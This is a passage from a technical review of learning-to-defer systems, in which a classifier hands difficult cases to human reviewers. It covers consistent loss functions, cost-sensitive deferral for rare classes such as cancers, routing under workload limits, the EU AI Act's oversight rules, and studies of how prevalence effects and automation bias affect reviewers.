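Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They compared individual doctors and a neural network with the grades that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Although the network's overall error rate was lower (4%, against about 5.5% for the doctors), the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the photographs. Dividing the photographs between the network and the doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the time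 doctors saved on easy photographs to have several doctors examine a difficult one.

To choose the photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the main network's errors, then ranked the photographs by the difference. This worked better than ranking by the main network's uncertainty alone. It found a group of 44% of the photographs on which the main network made no errors, compared with 35% for uncertainty. Ranking by the true difference in error rates worked much better still, so the predictions could be improved a lot.

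The network that predicts doctors' errors was trained on disagreement between doctors, because most training photographs had no agreed grade. If every doctor overlooks the same subtle sign, they don't disagree, and the photograph looks easy to grade. This is especially likely with rare presentations of a disease.

### The optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best label. The table compares this rule with a 90% confidence threshold.

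| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 70% | 92% |
| Reviewer's chance of being right | 60% | 99% |
| 90% confidence threshold | Defer | Model decides |
| Optimal rule | Model decides | Defer |

Scan A is blurred, so it is hard for both the model and the reviewer. Scan B is clear, and the reviewer can also compare it with the patient's earlier scans, which the model doesn't have. The threshold leads to 0.48 expected errors across the two scans (0.40 + 0.08), while the optimal rule leads to 0.31 (0.30 + 0.01). Even deferring neither scan would be better than using the threshold, at 0.38. A different threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that defers scan B also defers scan A.

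A review also takes time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by adding a fixed penalty for deferral to the loss from the reviewer's errors. The system then defers only if the reviewer's advantage in accuracy is greater than the penalty. If the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, the advantage depends only on the model's confidence, and the rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold. With a perfect reviewer, it becomes Chow's rule.

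### Accuracy is the wrong target for a rare class

Sending each case to the model or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right, isn't always best when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer detects 90% of rare cases and correctly clears 95% of common ones. If a scan has a 2% chance of belonging to the rare class, the model would label it common and have a 98% chance of being right, compared with 94.9% for the reviewer. The rule that minimises errors therefore lets the model clear the scan. But with the penalties used earlier (100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review), the average penalty is 2 for clearing the scan and about 0.75 for reviewing it.

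With this reviewer, minimising errors means deferring scans with a probability between 5.3% and 90.5%. Minimising cost means deferring those between 0.6% and 4.1%, because above that range raising the alarm without a review costs less. The ranges don't overlap, so an operator who wants to minimise cost but trains the deferral system on plain accuracy could send reviewers the wrong scans.

Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows any costs, so this is a flaw in how people use learning to defer rather than in the idea. But most of their experiments, and most of those described below, measure plain accuracy. To include costs, the system needs the chance of missing a rare case and the chance of raising a false alarm for each reviewer and case.

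### Adding a "defer" output

A classifier for K classes normally has K outputs. Mozannar and Sontag add one more, for deferral, and let the system take whichever action has the highest output. The outputs are positive and add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

−log(output for the true label) − [reviewer was right] × log(output for "defer"),

where the bracket equals 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. Every case rewards the network for a high output on the true label. A case that the reviewer got right also rewards a high "defer" output.

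Suppose the reviewer is right with probability q. This loss is smallest when the output for a label with probability p is p/(1 + q) and the output for "defer" is q/(1 + q). For scan B, the label outputs are 0.462 and 0.040 and the "defer" output is 0.497, so the system defers. For scan A, the label outputs are 0.438 and 0.188 and the "defer" output is 0.375, so the model decides. The outputs are in the same order as the probabilities, so the loss is consistent, meaning that a flexible enough network with enough data learns the optimal rule.

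When costs are unequal, the loss function weights each output by the highest cost of any action minus the cost of that output's action. In the running example, a rare case that the reviewer would detect has weights of 100 for "rare", 99.5 for "defer" and 0 for "common". A common case that the reviewer would clear has weights of 0 for "rare", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "common".

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the reviewer finds difficult. Joint training helps most when the model is simple or data are scarce. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulations with linear models, it raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over training the classifier and a model of the reviewer separately. They also simulated a reviewer for a set of small images with ten classes, who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training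 images, joint training gave 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separate models. With the loss proposed by Madras and colleagues, as Mozannar and Sontag implemented it, the system learned never to defer on these images, because the classifier's training loss fell to zero while the reviewer's stayed constant.

But a classifier that concentrates on what reviewers find difficult may be poor at everything else. A hospital that relied on such a model when its reviewers were away would probably get worse results than with an ordinary classifier.

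One of their tests used labels from real people, with about 50 annotators per image. The simulated reviewer gave each image a label drawn from its annotators' answers and was right 95.2% of the time. The joint system reached 96.3% accuracy, and the separate models reached 95.1%, slightly worse than the reviewer alone. The joint system deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the separate models. The test had no penalty for deferring, so it doesn't show which system would be better if each review carried one.

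Combining a model with a reviewer can also be more unfair than using either alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much false alarm rates differed between tweets in African-American English and other tweets when software flagged abusive tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system chose between them by comparing their estimated confidence, the gap rose to 0.45. A rare class could suffer in the same way, so an operator has to measure the miss rate for that class across the whole system.

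### Estimating how often the reviewer is right

The loss with a "defer" output ranks actions correctly but gives poor estimates of reviewer accuracy. In theory, the estimate is the "defer" output divided by 1 minus that output, so an output of 0.4 gives an estimated accuracy of 67%. But a trained network can also output 0.6, which gives an impossible accuracy of 150%. Operators need usable probabilities if they want to add costs or compare reviewers.

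Verma and Nalisnick proposed a one-versus-all loss in 2022 to solve this problem. Each label has its own yes-or-no output, and so does deferral. The deferral output estimates only the probability that the reviewer will be right, so its value always lies between 0 and 1 and can be used directly. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) reviews this loss and a later alternative, an asymmetric version of the original outputs that also produces valid probabilities. These estimates can still be wrong, especially for cases unlike those the reviewer has already seen.

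Mao also points out that minimising the original loss or the one-versus-all loss may not find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when the chosen family contains such a pair. Consistency doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the family contains every possible rule.

### Leaving the classifier alone

Many operators buy a classifier they can't retrain. Post-hoc methods keep it fixed and train only the deferral rule, using held-back cases with a true label, the model's answer and the reviewer's answer. In the simplest method, each case gets a target of −1 if only the reviewer was right, 1 if only the model was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. A small network learns to predict the target, and the system defers the cases with the lowest predictions.

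Another method, from *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026), reweights the held-back cases twice, once to emphasise those the model handles well and once to emphasise those the expert handles well. A small network then learns to tell the two weighted collections apart, and the system defers cases that look more typical of the expert's collection. The operator can change the share of cases deferred by moving a threshold, without retraining the network.

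In one limiting version, the score is the model's accuracy minus the expert's, divided by the sum of the two. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on one case and the expert 100%, while on a harder case the model is right 10% of the time and the expert 20%. Deferring either case raises expected accuracy on it by 10 percentage points, but this score ranks the harder case first for deferral (−0.33 against −0.05). When reviewers have limited time and all errors are equally bad, there is no reason to prefer the harder case.

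### When one expert is best for most cases

Cortes and colleagues study systems that choose among several reviewers, one of whom is best for most cases. A hospital might have a general radiologist who is the best reader for 95% of scans and a specialist in rare bone tumours who is better on the other 5%. A router can do well on average by always choosing the general radiologist. This imbalance between experts can occur even when all the classes are equally common.

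Their solution treats the experts as classes. For each training case, every expert gets a reward, which in one version is 1 minus the cost of using that expert. Dividing each reward by the total gives a probability for each expert, and the total becomes the weight of the case. Choosing an expert is then a cost-sensitive classification problem, so methods for imbalanced classes can be adapted to it.

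Cortes and colleagues give each expert a margin, and the loss divides the gap between two experts' scores by that margin. Their theory suggests making the margin roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of cases for which that expert is the target. A specialist with an eighth as many cases as another expert then has half the margin, so the same gap in scores counts about twice as much when the router sends one of the specialist's cases elsewhere. Training therefore pushes the router harder to learn when the specialist is needed.

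In one test, each of three simulated experts was perfect on its own share of 200 image classes, and the smallest share was 10%. An earlier method sent 0.04% of the images to the expert with the smallest share, and the new method sent it 10.07%. The overall error rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.7%, because an expert can receive the right number of images even when some are from classes outside its share.

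Another test routed exam questions to language models of three sizes. The largest model was the best choice for 82% of the questions. The earlier method sent 99.6% of them to that model and the new method sent 83%, but the error rate fell only from 43.8% to 42.5%, much less than the variation of 8 points between runs. The gain was clearer when the test added a penalty for using larger models to the penalty for errors. The earlier method then sent every question to the smallest model, while the new one sent 18% to the largest and reduced the average total penalty from 0.93 to 0.81.

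All the experts in these tests were models or simulations. The method would help with a rare cancer if a particular specialist were the best reader for it and the router had enough examples to learn this. If the general radiologist were the best reader for both common and rare cases, the rare ones would get no extra weight, and the operator would still have to set a high penalty for missing them.

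### Tests with long-tailed data and specialists

Soen and colleagues tested several post-hoc methods on image collections they had deliberately distorted. In the long-tailed test, 25 classes had 500 training images each and 75 classes had 50. A small network classified some images and deferred the rest to a larger network trained on the same unbalanced data. When it deferred half the images based on its confidence, accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 41.9% for random deferral. The density-ratio method did better than confidence, and the simple method of predicting which network would be right did better still.

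These results are weak evidence of how the deferral rule would perform on a hospital's rare classes. The test images were divided equally among the 100 classes, so three-quarters of them came from the tail. As in the tests by Narasimhan and colleagues, the rule also learned from far more examples of rare classes than a clinic could supply, about 50 from every class.

Soen and colleagues also tested specialised experts. A general network was right on 67.6% of ImageNet pictures. The expert was a stronger network trained on all the dog pictures. Two of its three versions were trained on only a small share of the other pictures. The table gives the whole system's accuracy when it deferred a quarter of the pictures.

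| | Expert trained on all pictures | Expert trained on dogs and 4% of the others | Expert trained on dogs and 2% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General network alone | 67.6% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| Expert alone | 70.8% | 43.1% | 34.1% |
| Random deferral | 68.4% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Deferral by confidence | 70.0% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Predicting who will be right | 70.2% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Density-ratio method | 70.2% | 66.5% | 65.9% |

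Deferring by confidence worked almost as well as the learned rules when the expert was good at everything. It did worse when the expert was a specialist, because many of the uncertain pictures weren't dogs. But with either specialist, every method made the system less accurate than the general network alone, because the test required it to defer a quarter of the pictures.

About 12% of ImageNet pictures show dogs. That share and the separate results for the other pictures imply that the specialist in the middle column was right on nearly 80% of dogs and the general network on about 71%. Sending only the dogs to the specialist would have raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point. An operator who fills a fixed number of review slots each day can repeat the mistake made in the test by giving human reviewers cases that the model would handle better.

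In a test on skin images, the expert specialised in moles and melanoma. The learned rules did better than random deferral, but the results combine all seven classes, so they don't show whether the system missed fewer melanomas.

### Fraud detection with limited staff

In fraud detection, each analyst can review only so many cases a day, so choosing the best reviewer for each case separately may overload one of them. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case, with these expected costs:

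| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Payment 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ana is better at both payments. If payment 2 arrives first and goes to her, Ben has to take payment 1, and the total cost is 8. Assigning the two payments together gives Ana payment 1 and Ben payment 2, for a total cost of 4. For a large batch, a solver can search for the assignment with the lowest total cost that keeps every analyst within the limit. This is like adding a penalty for using each analyst's time, with the largest penalties for the analysts in greatest demand.

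Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, combined this kind of assignment with learning to defer. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate each analyst's chance of error on each case, then used a solver to assign the cases. Their method needs only one analyst's decision for each training case, whereas many others need one from every analyst. It reduced the cost of errors by about 8% on average compared with the alternatives they tested.

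The study used only simulated analysts, in teams of nine, and synthetic bank account applications generated from real ones. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. Simulation let the researchers vary the analysts' skills and know every true label. But the analysts' errors followed formulas the researchers had written, and such errors may be easier to learn than those of real people. The study supports assigning cases jointly under workload limits, but it doesn't show how accurately a bank could estimate its own analysts' error rates.

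### A reviewer seen on 20 rare cases

Estimating those error rates is the main difficulty for this view. If 1% of cases belong to the rare class, a reviewer who reads a random sample must read about 2,000 cases to see 20 rare ones. If she detects 16 of them, her estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. A colleague who detected 12 of 20 would have an interval of 36% to 81%, so their records can't reliably show which of them is better.

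This uncertainty affects the routing. At the costs in the running example, and ignoring the reviewer's false alarms, the system should send her cases with the following probabilities of being rare:

| Reviewer's true detection rate | Range of probabilities to defer |
|---|---|
| 56% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| 94% | 0.5% to 7.1% |

Her record is consistent with a detection rate of either 94% or 56%. At 94%, she should see a patient with a 5% risk, but at 56%, that patient should go straight to a follow-up test, and she should see almost no patients.

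Learning to defer also requires more than an average for each reviewer. The system has to learn which rare cases she misses, and here she has missed only four. Mozannar and Sontag's theoretical bound reflects this problem in a term that depends on the number of mistakes the reviewer makes in the training data and shrinks slowly when she makes few. They take the bound as evidence that learning to defer to a person needs more data than learning to abstain.

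A reviewer's overall accuracy is much easier to estimate than her accuracy on rare cases but, like a model's, it mostly reflects common ones. A network that learns to predict whether she will be right may therefore give a high probability even for the kinds of cases where she tends to miss cancers. Her accuracy may also change when the system starts choosing which cases she sees. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers reviewers whose accuracy changes over time.

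### Learning about reviewers from less data

Pooling reviewers is the simplest remedy. If ten reviewers see 20 rare cases each and detect 160 of the 200, the interval for their average detection rate is 74% to 85%. An operator can then move each reviewer's estimate towards this average. If the average is given the same weight as 20 cases, the colleague who detected 12 of 20 gets an estimate of 70% rather than 60%. This reduces the effect of luck, but it also lowers the estimate for a true specialist, who is the most important reviewer to identify.

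*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) shows how pooling can hide differences in skill. The researchers combined real people's labels for small images into three groups and treated each group as one reviewer. They gave each reviewer a speciality by adding artificial errors outside four classes. Their method learned to choose the more suitable reviewers, but the researchers had created most of the differences it learned.

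Another approach is to learn from a small number of human decisions. In *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), Tailor and colleagues train a deferral rule on many reviewers so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of past decisions. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), DeSalvo and colleagues ask only some of the experts about each labelled case, so training requires fewer expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag used reviewers' answers for 5,000 images to predict whether the reviewer would be wrong on 50,000 more. Training on those predictions gave 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.0% when they used the 5,000 images only for a final round of training.

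A small set of demonstrations is useful here only if it includes rare cases. At a prevalence of 1%, a random set of 50 cases contains no rare case about 60% of the time. The hospital could instead give each new reviewer a test set with 50 confirmed cancers from its archive, mixed with healthy scans. If she detected 40 of the cancers, the interval for her detection rate would be 66% to 90%, much narrower than after 20 cases but still wide. Reviewers may also look harder during a test with many cancers than in ordinary work.

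*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to choose how many experts to consult on a case, so that the system can ask several when it isn't clear who is reliable. Asking several takes more of the reviewers' time, and it helps less if they all miss the same cancers.

An operator can also check the miss rate of the whole system, including the reviewers. This requires a set of past rare cases and the decision the system would have reached on each, whether the model or a reviewer made it. The usual conformal correction adds one miss and one case to the count. With 20 rare cases and a limit of 10%, the system passes only if it missed at most one, since (1 + 1)/21 is 9.5% and (2 + 1)/21 is 14.3%. This correction is enough if the deferral rule was fixed in advance. If the operator uses the same cases to choose the deferral threshold, the check may need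 a further margin, because deferring more cases can add reviewers' misses as well as remove the model's.

If the reviewer misses 20% of rare cases and the model does no better on any of them, no deferral threshold can meet a 10% limit on missed rare cases. The operator would have to bring in a second reader, send more patients straight to a follow-up test or accept a higher limit.

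## The case against treating human review as a safe default

Learning-to-defer methods estimate a reviewer's accuracy from past decisions and assume it will stay the same once the system is running. Sceptics reject that assumption. Deferral moves a possible error from the model to the reviewer, whose error rate depends partly on the mix of cases in the queue and the information the system provides.

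In the 10,000-case example, deferral reduces total misses only if reviewers miss fewer than 10 (about 17%) of the 60 rare cases they receive. A modest change in reviewers' behaviour can make the system better or worse than the model alone.

### Policies that rely on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, object that institutions bring in algorithms to make up for human weaknesses and then ask humans to guard against the algorithms. Overseers also often have many cases to get through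 on a tight schedule, as Green pointed out in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green's critique covers human oversight in general, including people who check an algorithm's recommendation. But a reviewer who receives a deferred case may have no recommendation to check, so evidence that people fail to correct bad advice doesn't settle how well they handle deferred cases.

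The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply each system so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret or overrule its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must make sure their overseers are competent.

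None of these duties applies yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

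Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may be wrong. The only human failing it mentions is over-reliance on the system's output, which is a smaller danger when the system gives no answer. Reviewers of deferred cases can make other mistakes, and the best documented is overlooking things they rarely see.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also declared images empty much more quickly when tools were rare. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of luggage, observers missed 20% of targets when half the images contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

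People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. False alarms therefore tend to fall as misses rise.

The effect also occurs in professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested officers who had just finished training. The officers searched five sets of bags, and banned items were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers were better at spotting the items in the fourth set and remained better in the fifth, when the items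 were rare again. Practice may account for some of the improvement in the fifth set.

The evidence that most closely matches a hospital's deferral queue comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each of these mammograms went to one radiologist. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

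| | Ordinary work, about 1% cancer | Test session, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in ordinary work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Most of these cancers were therefore visible to someone looking for them in the right frame of mind.

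But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the test session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think this would have made them less careful, if anything. The error rates suggest that the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy scans in the test session, not just more willing to report cancer. They found 88% of the cancers with a false alarm rate of 27%. Under the standard statistical model of such decisions, they would have needed a false alarm rate of about 42% to find that many if they had told the scans apart only as well as they did in the clinic. Something other than prevalence may have helped them, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

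*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Some misses in the laboratory may also be keypress errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that observers who nearly always answer "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that key too quickly.

In the 10,000-case example, the two miss rates from the mammography study fall on either side of the break-even point. If reviewers miss 12% of the 60 deferred rare cases, the whole system misses about 27 rare cases, and if they miss 30%, it misses about 38. The model alone misses 30. An operator who measured reviewers' accuracy in a test session with many cancers could therefore expect deferral to reduce the number of missed cases when it would in fact increase it.

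### When one class fills the queue

The system determines how common rare cases are in the review queue. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects reviewers, using a two-step design. The first step examined three deferral methods. One defers cases when confidence is low, one relies on a comparison with predicted human error, and one trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

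In the chest X-ray dataset, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the three methods deferred 10% of all test cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. For the other three datasets, Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class, retrained the models and again deferred 10% of the test cases. The table shows that class's share of the queue before and after the removal.

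| Dataset | Low confidence | Comparison with human error | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, 2 classes | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Abusive tweets, 3 classes | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
| Everyday images, 10 classes | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

A clinic wouldn't normally see queues this extreme. In the galaxy and tweet tests, the class that fills the queue is rare in training but common among the test cases, whereas a disease that is rare in training is usually rare among patients too. If the test X-rays had the same mix as the training ones, collapsed lungs would make up only 12% to 16% of the queue. At a prevalence of 1%, if a system defers a tenth of its cases, rare cases can make up at most 10% of the queue, even if it defers every one of them.

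For the second step, Pesenti and colleagues recruited people online to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth (with visible features such as spiral arms). They told participants that an AI model had flagged these images for human involvement, but not how many of each kind to expect, and gave them no feedback. They assigned participants at random to one of three queues. After they excluded people who left the browser tab more than once, 226 participants remained. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

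| Queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 smooth, 75 non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 135 smooth, 15 non-smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 15 smooth, 135 non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common in their queue. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised a larger share of the non-smooth ones than people with an even mix did, whereas the prevalence effect predicts that they would overlook them. The average of the two class accuracies hardly changed across the queues, at 75%, 74% and 72%. The skewed queues mainly shifted errors onto the larger class, which cut overall accuracy by about ten points.

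Pesenti and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the test-taker's effect. Students who have ticked "C" five times in a row start to doubt the next "C" because they expect the right answers to be mixed. Similarly, participants may have expected a fairly even queue and begun to see spiral arms in smooth galaxies. Consistent with this, the accuracy figures imply that people given the 90% smooth queue called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth. If they had been as accurate as the people given an even mix, they would have called about 67% smooth.

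The direct evidence for the explanation is less convincing. In the skewed queues, the longer participants had repeated one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they changed it. But this would happen even if they judged every image separately. A long run is usually of the common answer, so a change after it is usually to the uncommon answer, which is usually wrong in a 90:10 queue. At the accuracy levels in the mostly smooth queue, someone who ignored earlier answers would be right on about 64% of changes after a single answer and 43% after a run of five.

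Another possible explanation is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a target as targets become scarcer. Cox compares it with the prevalence effect and examines the role of feedback in both. If people had gradually widened their concept in the galaxy study, they should have made more errors as the session went on, but their accuracy stayed level across three blocks of 50 images.

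The participants were lay people who earned small payments for a task with no consequences, and they never found out whether they were right. Radiologists know that most scans are healthy and sometimes learn how their patients fared. The participants also judged one object in the centre of an image, rather than searching for a small lesion. A real reviewer's errors could therefore shift either way. If the galaxy result carried over to the example's queue of 940 common and 60 rare cases, the false alarm rate would rise by ten percentage points, adding about 94 false alarms, and the detection rate for rare cases would rise by eight points, adding about five detections. If the prevalence effect dominated, reviewers would raise fewer false alarms and miss more rare cases. In either case, an accuracy rate measured on one mix of cases may not hold for another.

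### What to tell the reviewer

An operator also has to decide whether to show reviewers the model's answer and whether to tell them that the model deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested every combination with 198 people. Each person judged whether an animal was present in each of 80 wildlife-camera images that a model had deferred. The images were chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

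| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because the message warned them that the image was difficult.

Seeing the model's answer hurt accuracy because people anchored on it, shifting their own judgement towards it. When they saw the answer but weren't told that the model had deferred, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the model had right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had wrong. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so showing its answer could raise accuracy less than it could lower it. They were also more easily swayed when unsure, as they often are with deferred cases.

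An even more worrying result for deferral is that people in the study who hadn't seen the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. The volunteers who originally labelled the full collection had been right about 96% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the people and images were different. A reviewer's accuracy on all cases can therefore be a very poor guide to their accuracy on the model's errors.

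More recent work with clinicians suggests that the deferral message can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician began with three cases without AI. In the next six, half saw all the model's predictions. For the other half, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

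| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The middle column shows automation bias, since clinicians who followed wrong predictions both gave unneeded treatments and missed needed ones. Deferral removed the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Bondi and colleagues' participants had only one question to answer about each camera image, so they couldn't be distracted in this way.

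The rate of missed treatments rose 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience may help. But the experienced group also included more men, doctors and older people. Because everyone saw the cases without AI first, tiredness could have contributed to the rise from 31% to 42%. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two randomly formed AI groups, in which deferral made no difference to missed treatments.

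### How a richer queue may help

Supporters of deferral can reasonably answer the evidence on rare targets by pointing out that deferral makes rare cases more common in the review queue. In the example, 1% of all 10,000 cases are rare, compared with 6% of the deferred cases (60 of 1,000). If people find more targets when targets are more common, deferral should make reviewers more alert as well as sending them the difficult cases.

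In a mobile game about airport security, players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency.

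If the radiologists' miss rate followed the same pattern as it fell from 30% at 1% prevalence to 12% at 50%, it would be about 22% at 6%. Reviewers would then miss 13 of the 60 deferred rare cases, for a total of 33 misses. That is slightly worse than the model alone. People reading all 10,000 cases would miss slightly fewer, 30 of the 100 rare ones, but would have to do ten times as much reading. These figures assume that deferred cases are no harder than others, which the wildlife study gives reason to doubt.

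The game data also show a limit to enrichment. Players were sensitive to how often each item appeared, not just to how often they found anything. In a queue with 6% cancers, an unusual kind of tumour may still appear only once in every 2,000 scans, and reviewers may go on missing it. If the model confidently labels scans with that tumour as healthy, they won't reach the queue.

### Measures that researchers have tested

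Attempts to weaken the prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and giving feedback on them, but it also caused more false alarms. For a hospital that considers a missed cancer 100 times worse than a false alarm, the extra false alarms may be worth accepting.

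A gentler version spreads practice images with known answers through the ordinary work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this reduced misses in a laboratory letter search, but mainly for the kind of target that appeared in the practice images. A clinic would therefore need practice scans of each unusual tumour it worried about. Practice scans also may not be the best use of readers' time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

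Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward than finding common ones, although prevalence still affected performance more than reward did.

For deferred cases, the evidence supports hiding the model's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Telling people that the model had deferred improved accuracy on wildlife images, but given Jabbour and colleagues' results, a hospital should test the wording of that message on its own staff and count missed cases separately from false alarms.

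### Measures that remain proposals

Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the queue may contain more of some classes than others, and building deferral methods that model how reviewers' accuracy changes with the mix. Telling reviewers is easy, but it could help or harm their accuracy. Knowing the mix may stop a reviewer from seeing spiral arms in smooth galaxies, but a reviewer who learns that 94% of the queue is healthy may stop looking for tumours. Jabbour and colleagues propose formally training clinicians to keep considering a condition after the model has withheld its opinion on it.

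Green wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval. For a deferral system, the most relevant evidence would be the reviewers' miss rate on the queue they will receive, with the messages they will see. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make hidden test cases a routine part of quality control, which would measure that rate. The process would be slow, since they took nine months to add 50 cancers while keeping the prevalence near 1%.

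## Does low confidence find the errors on rare classes?

A system that defers by confidence never sends people the rare cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence. It protects a rare class only if the model's errors on that class tend to have lower confidence scores than its correct answers, which isn't true on some datasets.

### Five datasets with a misleading clue

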